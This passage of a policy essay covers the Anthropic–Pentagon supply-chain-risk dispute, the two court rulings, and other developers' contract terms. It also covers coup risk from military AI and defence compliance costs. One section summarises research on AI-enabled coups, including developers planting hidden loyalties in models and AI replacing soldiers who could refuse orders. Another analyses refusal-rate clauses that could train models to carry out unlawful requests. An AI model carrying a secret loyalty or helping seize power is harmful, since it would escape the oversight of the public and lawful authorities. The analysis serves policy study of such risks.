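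On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but added that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products could let someone sabotage or spy on government systems. He also raised the opposite possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

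Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal determinations on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

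### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic (2026) challenged the designations in separate courts. The wording of the laws helps explain why it won one case and lost the other.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Section 4713 of the federal purchasing code |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2011 | 2018 |
| Who may use it | The defense secretary and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force | Heads of federal agencies |
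| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that source might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | The same acts, but also extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

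Both laws require the official to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. According to Lawfare, Congress passed the 2011 law after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified networks. Lawfare called the law's key terms "espionage verbs".

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government's whole rationale was in Michael's four-page memo, and that the government now conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining claim was that Anthropic could not be trusted, which officials had based largely on the company's statements to the press. Lin thought the government's conduct showed that it did not really fear sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential days before he declared it a threat. Michael had kept negotiating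 after the designation, and other officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, for cybersecurity.

Lin held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a hearing beforehand and gone beyond the 2011 law. She stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, but she struck down the much broader punishment. Even the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which has no military role, had stopped using Claude.

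The D.C. Circuit appeals court saw the dispute as one over a contract in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk under the 2018 law. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude. These restrictions had stopped government users from doing what they wanted more than once, and the argument over the live operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterwards. The 2018 law lets an agency delay the notice when there is an urgent national security need.

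On free speech, Katsas pointed to the timing. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and Amodei had published a long essay on AI weapons in January, yet the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term, according to the opinion as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the 2018 law did not authorize the action against Anthropic, so she did not need to decide the free speech question. At the hearing in May she had openly criticized Hegseth's decision, while Katsas and Rao had worried about how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

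The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" could reconcile the two courts on the statutes, but on the Constitution they drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Katsas is more persuasive about what started the dispute, because Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term and Anthropic could have met it by signing. Lin is more persuasive about what followed, because banning ordinary business between Anthropic and a defense contractor's payroll department does not make a weapon more reliable and is hard to explain except as punishment.

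Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons. If restrictions like these can make a supplier a risk under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, all of the Pentagon's model developers are potentially exposed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticized the ruling for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, supported Anthropic in court, but the problem is real. However, the majority relied on more than the existence of restrictions, and a later court could confine the ruling to a supplier that had quarreled with the Pentagon over a specific operation.

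On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. Anthropic argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. It also objected that Hegseth had skipped the notice that Congress required. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) supported the petition's reading of the statute, noting that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key terms when Congress's own words indicated a different meaning.

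The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the court appears not to have ruled on the petition by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. That forecast relies on only three cases, and full courts rarely grant such petitions.

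So far, Anthropic's victory in California has not returned Claude to the Pentagon's networks. Lin's orders did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and the designation under the 2018 law still stands.

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI published some of the terms of its own classified agreement. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI soon added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards in place. Amodei, whose company OpenAI had just replaced, called these safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff that leaked to the press, according to the California court.

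The two companies' limits sound alike but have different sources. Anthropic would have banned the two uses even where the law allowed them. OpenAI mostly wrote existing law and policy into its contract. It said the clauses refer to the rules in force at signing, so a looser policy later would not loosen the contract. This protection is useful, but it adds no limits beyond those the government had already set for itself in early 2026.

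xAI had reportedly agreed to all lawful uses a few days before OpenAI. Google's classified agreement reportedly allows any lawful government purpose too. It includes a statement that the model is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. With at least three developers willing to sell on roughly these terms, the Pentagon had little reason to accept Anthropic's.

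Another piece of OpenAI contract text went beyond permitted uses and called for "minimal refusal rates" from the models. OpenAI says this was a rejected draft, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a complete signed contract that would show whether this is true.

A military buyer can have good reason to ask for a contract clause that limits how often a model refuses requests. A bomb disposal team has to ask about explosives, and a model that treats those questions as threats is useless to it. But a target for the refusal rate counts every refusal as a failure. Suppose a model refuses 50 requests out of 1,000, and 48 of those refused are harmless and two are unlawful. The developer could cut refusals to five by teaching the model to recognize legitimate military work, or by making it less cautious about everything. Both would meet the target, but a model trained the second way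 would probably carry out the unlawful requests. The clause would also affect the model's behavior whether or not anyone consults the contract, because it would change the model's training.

### Should elected officials set the limits?

The first argument for public control is accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can defund or forbid a program, but nobody outside Anthropic can remove Amodei. If every supplier wrote its own rules, an officer might also have to remember which tasks each model would help with, and could discover a limit at a critical moment. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for a military that depends on the supplier. Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the government.

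The limits a private supplier sets are not necessarily humane. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Sevastopol, where Ukraine planned to attack Russian warships with drones. He said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. A businessman thus decided how far an American partner could go in defending itself. SpaceX now supplies one of the Pentagon's three general AI models.

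The weak point in this argument is the word "lawful", because executive branch lawyers usually decide what the law allows the military to do, often in secret. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it used commercially purchased phone location data, including data from Americans' phones, without a warrant, and that it considered this legal. Using a model to combine such data with other records on millions of people might also be legal, although no legislature has voted for it. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

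Limits set by the supplier could provide a check on how the military uses AI. Surveillance programs used to need many analysts, and targeting operations many soldiers, any of whom could object, refuse an unlawful order or go to the press. A model that replaces most of these people removes most of these checks, and a limit set by its developer restores one. Developers also know things about their models that officials don't. If Anthropic was right that Claude could not reliably tell a fighter from a civilian, then its limit on Claude's use was a safety warning as well as a moral position.

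But developers abandon their limits when it suits them. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons a year later. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions during the talks with the Pentagon, and a new chief executive or a bad year for sales could have led it to drop those too.

The number of suppliers matters to both arguments. If the Pentagon had only one model, a limit on its use would be close to the veto that Hegseth described, and officers might have no way around it in an emergency. The limit would also be an obstacle to abuse. If only one of four suppliers sets limits, the Pentagon can send a forbidden task to another supplier's model, so the limit does little to hinder operations or prevent abuse.

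Limits on both uses would therefore be safest in a statute, which would bind every supplier and could survive a change of defense secretary. Congress could also require the Pentagon to report how it applies the limits. No current law appears to contain either limit in the form Anthropic wanted. Until one does, letting a supplier refuse a use and lose the contract would be safer than forcing it to agree, because the military can buy elsewhere and the public at least learns that an expert thought the use was dangerous.

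### Buying from several developers to prevent a coup

Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, especially soldiers, and coups fail when enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI able to fight, spy and plan could make those people unnecessary. They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could deploy AI that is openly loyal to them, a developer or an intruder could build in a hidden loyalty, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems for itself.

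Proposed safeguards against coups include having governments buy military AI from several providers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. The proposals also call for AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and for developers' rules and government contracts to require this.

Buying from several developers helps because one company's model, if it had a hidden loyalty, would control only part of the force. How much this helps depends on how many systems an abuse requires. Suppose each supplier's model has a 10% chance of going along with a serious abuse, independently of the others, and the military divides its work equally among them.

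| Suppliers | Chance that at least one model goes along | Chance that most models go along |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |

Having more suppliers makes a coup, the rarest and worst abuse, much harder, because a coup would probably need most of the AI systems. More suppliers also make smaller abuses easier, such as illegal surveillance, which may need only one system. An official who wants a list of people who attended a protest can try each model in turn, and is more likely to succeed with five models than with one.

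Using models from several suppliers protects less against a coup if the models don't behave independently. A standard clause allowing any lawful use is not a problem by itself, since a coup is unlawful, but a standard demand for very few refusals would push every supplier's model toward compliance. Running all the models through one integrator's platform would also give whoever controls that platform a way to reach them all at once.

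Having several suppliers also offers less protection when the danger comes from the buyer. A company founder can corrupt one company's model by planting a secret loyalty in it, but a president or defense secretary can give orders to every supplier. The safeguard that matters against such a leader is whether the models, and the people still working with them, will refuse an illegal order. That makes the Pentagon's push against refusals more worrying, although nothing in the Anthropic dispute suggests that anyone intended a coup.

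### A buyer that can punish

In the bargaining example, a supplier that refuses can at worst lose the sale. A designation adds a penalty that can also affect its business with other customers. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company in fear or confusion.

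If the measures cut Anthropic's revenue by $3 billion at a 25% margin, it would lose $750 million in profit, 30 times what it would lose with the Pentagon award alone. Even if it expected a two-in-three chance that the courts would block them, its expected loss would be $250 million. A developer that valued its limits at $100 million a year would keep them if it stood to lose only the award, but would drop them if it faced the designation.

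The figures come from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to make them large. The government pointed out that the company's revenue grew in the spring. Lin gave that growth little weight, because her order in March had already suspended the measures.

None of these numbers depends on how many suppliers the Pentagon has. A designation does a supplier the same harm whether it has two rivals or ten, but having more rivals to turn to makes a ban less harmful to the Pentagon. For a supplier that the Pentagon couldn't replace, Hegseth had the Defense Production Act. Lin treated the two threats as contradictory, and they do conflict as evidence of whether Hegseth feared sabotage. But they are compatible as bargaining tools, because the designation works on a replaceable supplier and the act works on an essential one. No court appears to have decided whether the government may use the act to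 remove limits from an AI model.

The Justice Department has described a narrower penalty than Hegseth announced. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the department's lawyers told the California court that the designation under the 2011 law would not stop contractors from using Claude on work for other customers. They said a contractor could also use it as a general tool to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told the contractor not to. The D.C. Circuit upheld only the exclusion of Anthropic from the Pentagon's contracts and subcontracts. If the penalty goes no further than that, much of the $3 billion is safe.

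A company considering its first refusal can't count on the narrow version, though. It would have to pay lawyers for months while losing customers, as Anthropic did. The measures have also affected companies outside the dispute. Trade associations told the court that their members feared being treated the same way without any findings or process. Anthropic makes the same point about American companies in general in its rehearing petition, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

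The Pentagon doesn't need this power to get a model without limits. Lawfare noted that the government can end its relationship with a vendor by ordinary means, and that Anthropic was offering to help it do so. Just Security warned against using a tool meant to protect the most sensitive military systems to settle a dispute over contract terms. Officials might reply that ending one contract would not have removed Claude from the products of Palantir and other contractors. That is a fair reason for an order covering Pentagon systems, but not for a ban on unrelated business.

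If the full court sides with Henderson, a developer that refuses a use will again risk losing little more than the Pentagon's business. If the ruling stands, each developer will have to weigh its limits on use against a possible designation, even if the Pentagon adds a fourth or fifth supplier.

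## Can security rules stay strict without shrinking the market?

The military can drop a supplier that is careless, overpriced or unwilling to do a job only if it can buy from someone else. Strict security rules don't have to remove that option. Part of what small firms spend on compliance comes from vague instructions and repeated paperwork, which the Pentagon could cut without giving up any protection. Reducing their remaining costs means that someone else pays or that small firms come to depend on a larger firm.

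### What industry told the Pentagon

When the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said compliance costs, a shortage of assessors and complex timelines were driving away newcomers and small firms, MeriTalk reported. The CMMC Reform Task Force then asked industry seven questions, five of them about cost and burden, according to Secureframe (2026), a compliance vendor. Officials collected more than 1,100 written responses and held meetings that drew over 3,000 people, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*.

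The responses support only part of Davies's explanation. *CMMC Pause*, the security firm Hive Systems' account of reporting by Federal News Network, describes internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses. Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and not knowing which information they had to protect. Some named the cost of outside assessments. But most of these expenses come from the 110 requirements, which the suspension left in place.

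Only 509 of the 997 responses came from the defense industry, so the majority support that Davies reported for the pause doesn't show that most contractors wanted it. According to Cummings's *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (2026), universities asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's compliance experts. The Cyber AB argued that self-assessment had failed and that the government could not audit so many firms itself. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon official who helped create CMMC, opposed loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026).

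By late October the task force had outlined several options. The quicker ones were giving assessors more consistent guidance, marking CUI better and explaining more clearly which systems need protection. The slower ones were crediting work done under other security frameworks, setting new deadlines for fixing certain gaps, moving to a newer revision of the NIST standard, and restarting the suspended assessments in a narrower form. Hive Systems emphasized that the Pentagon had not approved any of them.

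Summit 7, another compliance vendor, doubted in *The DoD Said This Was Out of Scope* (2026) that the Pentagon could finish new regulations before the 2028 election. If it can't, small firms will mostly have to rely on changes that need only new guidance.

### Lowering the cost

Better marking of CUI is the most attractive of these changes because it removes a cost instead of passing it to someone else. Officials who label too much information as controlled force suppliers to secure more computers and train more people. Davies's office wrote in a LinkedIn post, which Harper quoted, that inconsistent marking had caused "operational friction". Stakeholders recommended standard guidance for common types of data and marking each portion of a document separately. If only a tenth of the fighter jet's maintenance records were controlled, Larkfield could keep those on a small separate network and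 handle the rest on its ordinary systems.

Instructions alone may not change much, because an official can be blamed for a leak after marking too little, while somebody else pays the extra expense of marking too much. Federal rules already let a contractor challenge a marking, but a small firm may not want to quarrel with its customer. The same incentive leads prime contractors to demand Level 2 from subcontractors that handle no CUI. CSIS suggested discouraging this, but a prime that bears the risk of a breach would probably need a firmer rule, such as a requirement to name the data it expects to share.

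Grants shift compliance costs from firms to governments without reducing them. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon let small defense suppliers or manufacturers use certain state grants for CMMC, and CSIS proposed copying these programs in other states or nationally. No study appears to have measured whether the grants brought new firms into defense work. Firms in states without a program get nothing, and some of the money will go to firms that would have complied anyway.

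The formula n = √(S/F) gives a rough estimate of what grants could achieve. In the earlier $20 million niche, where Level 2 costs left seven firms, a grant covering half of the compliance cost lowers each firm's fixed costs from $0.4 million to $0.3 million and raises the number of firms to eight. The grants cost taxpayers $0.8 million a year in total, while the extra competition cuts prices by about 2%, saving $0.4 million. Lower prices alone therefore don't justify the grants, so the Pentagon would also have to value the eighth firm as a possible replacement for the others.

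CSIS also proposed ten-year loans from the Small Business Administration for one-time compliance costs. Firms could repay them gradually through their contract rates, and the government might forgive loans to firms that meet performance targets. A loan spares a firm from paying before its first sale, but it doesn't make a risky bid worthwhile. Suppose compliance costs Larkfield $300,000, between the two official estimates, and it again has a one-in-four chance of earning $600,000 from the fighter jet contract. The table ignores interest.

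| Terms of the loan | Larkfield's average result from bidding | Average cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield always repays | −$150,000 | None |
| Forgiven if Larkfield wins and performs well | −$75,000 | $75,000 |
| Forgiven if Larkfield bids and loses | +$75,000 | $225,000 |

Larkfield would compete only if the government offered a loan that it would forgive after a failed bid. This is also the most expensive kind of loan, and it would attract firms with little chance of winning unless officials checked that each bid was serious.

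Clearer rules on charging compliance costs to contracts would need less new money, because the Pentagon already pays much of the bill indirectly. Stacy Bostjanick, who then led CMMC, expected contractors to pass the cost on and told program managers to prepare for higher budgets, according to Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025). But a rule that covers only existing contracts would mostly help firms that already have them. To help newcomers, the Pentagon would have to let firms recover what they spent on security before their first award.

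### Sharing the cost

Many small firms can share one secure system. PreVeil, which sells encrypted email and file storage, told the task force that it protects CUI for more than 3,000 small and medium contractors, at less than $10,000 a year each. These are the vendor's own figures, and the price excludes assessment, training and the servers on which a company like Larkfield runs its software. Even so, they suggest that sharing can greatly reduce a large part of the cost.

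Contractors that share an outside IT provider also each pay to have it checked. Summit 7 argued for certifying each provider once and letting its clients inherit the result, as it says the original CMMC rule would have done. If checking the provider adds $10,000 to each client's assessment, a hundred clients pay $1 million every three years. Certifying the provider once for $100,000 would save $900,000.

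Sharing moves some market power to the host, and how much depends on the size of the hosting market. PreVeil called its base of 3,000 small and medium contractors arguably the largest in the industry, but that is less than 4% of the roughly 80,000 firms that need Level 2. Microsoft's cloud for government work may well serve more of them. The table applies the same formula to hosts, using invented prices and fixed costs.

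| What the host provides | Customers | Yearly fee | Yearly fixed cost of each host | Hosts the market supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and email for CUI | 80,000 | $10,000 | $5 million | 12 |
| A Secret cloud for small software firms | 300 | $100,000 | $10 million | 1 |

Ordinary CUI hosting could therefore stay competitive, while classified hosting for small firms could end up with a single seller. Stricter rules also let that seller charge more, since a customer will pay up to the cost of getting its own approval. At Level 3, that cost could be more than half of Larkfield's defense sales.

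The Pentagon could limit this power by requiring hosts to publish their prices, give notice before dropping a customer and hand over the security evidence a customer needs to move elsewhere. It could also refuse to rely on a host that sells competing tools, although that would exclude Palantir's FedStart, one of the few services of this kind. The government could run a host itself. In 2024 the Army announced a pilot of NCODE, a shared secure workspace for small firms, but there seems to be no public evaluation of it. The Pentagon's existing help is more modest. Its small business office points firms to Project Spectrum, which offers free tools and training.

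Reusing approvals lowers the cost without creating a powerful host. If one base has authorized Larkfield's tool, officials at the next can accept its test results instead of ordering new tests. In May 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, told officials to do this by default. The new approval process the Pentagon announced in September 2025 again included reuse of assessments among its principles, which suggests that officials had not been doing it reliably.

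The second official has reason to be reluctant, because that official takes the blame if the tool fails but gets little credit for the time and money saved. The first test may also have missed something, and everyone who reuses it inherits the mistake. The Pentagon could make reuse safer by requiring officials to share full test results and report new flaws to one another. It could also require anyone who refuses an existing approval to explain why in writing.

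### Fitting the rules to the risk

Section 1513 already directs the Pentagon to match AI security requirements to the technology and the supplier's role. Strict rules are most justified for protecting the weights of the most capable models. On the earlier estimates, such rules would barely reduce the number of frontier developers, while Level 3 costs could leave a small software niche with three firms instead of ten. Applying strict rules to firms that develop or host powerful models, and lighter ones to firms that only send requests to them, would therefore avoid most of the harm to competition.

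How strict a firm's security rules are should depend on what it holds, not on its size. CSIS pointed out that a theft of weapons data does the same harm whether the victim is a small business or a large one. The strict rules would apply to a forty-person company that stores a frontier model's weights but not to a large company that stores only public manuals. Larkfield would fall in between, because its records need protection even though it never holds the model.

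No country appears to have tested a scheme like this for military AI. Buyers might demand the strict tier where a lighter one would do, as prime contractors have with CMMC. Developers would also have an incentive to argue that their models fall just below the strict tier, so an independent body would have to measure capability and retest as models improve. A small application can also be dangerous if it helps choose targets or someone poisons its data, so lighter protection of weights shouldn't mean lighter testing of what the software does.

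The Pentagon could also replace compulsory outside assessments with random inspections. Assessing 80,000 firms every three years takes about 26,700 assessments a year. Inspecting a random 5% of them each year would take 4,000 inspections and cost the government at least $125 million, based on the Pentagon's estimate of a small firm's assessment fee. A newcomer would pay no assessment fee before its first bid but would still have to meet the standard.

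Each firm would face about a 14% chance of inspection over three years, so the penalty for a false self-assessment would have to be large enough to deter firms from filing one. Inspecting at that rate is weaker than checking every firm but much stronger than the five audits the Pentagon's inspector general carried out in six years. Continuous monitoring, which Davies favors, could catch problems sooner, but it would add another fixed cost if every firm had to buy its own system.

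### Requiring choice

Cheaper compliance helps firms enter the market, but it doesn't stop the Pentagon from depending on one of them. The Pentagon can prevent that directly through its purchasing terms. It can keep at least two suppliers authorized for each important task, require them to export data in a form that others can use, and own the interfaces through which the parts of a system exchange data. If the Air Force owned the connection between Larkfield's tool and the system that orders spare parts, a rival wouldn't have to rebuild it.

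The buyer pays for this choice. In the earlier example, approving the rival in advance cuts the maximum premium Larkfield could charge from about $267,000 a year to $100,000. That could save the Air Force up to $667,000 over four years, but the approval costs $400,000. The Air Force saves money overall only if Larkfield would otherwise have charged close to the maximum and keeping the rival's approval current costs less than about $67,000 a year.

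Congress has considered such terms since December 2024, when Senators Elizabeth Warren and Eric Schmitt proposed the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act. That version expired, according to AGORA. On 15 May 2025, Senator Warren's office announced a new version with sponsors in both chambers (*Warren, Schmitt Renew Bipartisan Fight for More Competition*, 2025).

The new bill applies to cloud, data and model suppliers with at least $50 million in Pentagon contracts in any of the previous five years, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for certain requirements relating to cloud, data infrastructure*. It would require competitive awards and give the government exclusive rights to its own data. It would also direct the Pentagon to prioritize interoperability, modular open systems and the use of several clouds, unless doing so is infeasible or a national security risk,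 according to Congress Docket's *To provide for certain requirements relating to cloud, data infrastructure*, which covers the House version.

The sponsors' case is sound, but *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* (2025), from Senator Warren's office, overstates it by treating the $9 billion ceiling on the four cloud companies' contract as money already awarded.

The separate bill has made no progress in the Senate Armed Services Committee, but parts of it may pass in the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027.

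| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June 2026 | The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defense bill |
| June 2026 | The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9, including AI competition terms |
| 8 December 2026 | Date of a new House text of the bill, under the name of committee chairman Mike Rogers |

Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported the House vote, and Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures* reported the Senate vote. According to the *Executive Summary of the FY 27 NDAA* from Senator Warren's office, the Senate committee's terms would require a competitive process for buying AI and cloud services, give priority to technology from several vendors, promote interoperability and bar contractors from training commercial products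 on Pentagon information. The summary does not list the yearly public reports on market concentration in the *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025*, the first of which would be due in January 2027, according to Congress.wiki.

The December text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, contains a joint explanatory statement, which suggests that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on it. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that the AI competition terms survived the negotiations. Negotiators can drop such terms late. MeriTalk reported that they left out the bipartisan GAIN AI Act, on sales of advanced chips, the previous year. The competition terms don't bind the Pentagon until the president signs a bill that contains them.

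Even if these proposals become law, officials could give several vendors "priority" and still choose one. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* criticized an earlier defense bill for encouraging agencies to seek better data and software rights without requiring them to. The fiscal year 2026 defense law goes a little further for intelligence agencies by requiring model contract terms on data rights, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Such rules have taken hold slowly in weapons programs. Congress required open, modular designs for major programs starting after January 2019. Six years later, GAO found that 14 of the 20 programs it reviewed were using them to some extent, but that most had planned for them poorly.

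### Building government capacity

Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI infrastructure, especially the data systems from which models produce intelligence. They would still have it buy commercial technology where that saves money. They accept that the government would face inefficiencies and upfront costs while it built up expertise.

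They don't give a price. A team of 300 engineers at $300,000 each, including overhead, would cost $90 million a year before computing costs. That is more than a third of the $243.9 million ceiling on the Pentagon's no-bid purchase of Palantir software. The team would need several years to replace that software, and the Pentagon would have to pay for both in the meantime. The Pentagon would also struggle to hire engineers at federal salaries.

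The record of government-built AI is short and discouraging. The Air Force launched its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, in 2024. The Army blocked it the following year over data security concerns, and the Air Force later replaced it with commercial services. A publicly owned system thus had the same trouble winning another service's approval as a private one does. But a chatbot competes directly with the products that companies improve fastest, so the underlying data is a better candidate for public ownership. The Pentagon's records, the links between them and the rules on who may see them change more slowly than models do, and they are why leaving Palantir would be so expensive.

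The Pentagon could start by owning the data formats and connections for new projects and hiring enough engineers to test and maintain them. Rebuilding all of Maven would cost far more and could interrupt a system that commanders use in combat. Little money would be lost if a small team failed, but a government platform that everyone must use would become another monopoly, with no competitor to expose its faults.

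The remedies differ in how much they do beyond keeping suppliers in the market.

| Remedy | Number of suppliers | Oversight | Switching | Control of model behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants, loans and charging rules | More, if newcomers qualify | No direct effect | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Narrower marking of CUI | More small firms | Easier, with fewer systems to inspect | No direct effect | No direct effect |
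| Shared hosting | More tools, perhaps fewer hosts | Easier, but one flaw can reach many firms | Harder if the host controls the approvals | Host gains influence |
| Reused approvals | More small firms | Weaker if the first test was poor | Easier | No direct effect |
| Rules that fit the risk | More small firms | Evaluators can focus on dangerous systems | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Several suppliers, portable data, public interfaces | Keeps rivals in the market | Easier to compare suppliers | Easier | Pentagon gains over any one supplier |
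| Government-run data systems | Little direct effect | Easier, if the staff are good | Easier | Pentagon gains |

The last column is not a list of safety benefits. If the Pentagon can replace any supplier and runs the systems around the models, it can more easily avoid a developer's limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, unless Congress has written those limits into law.
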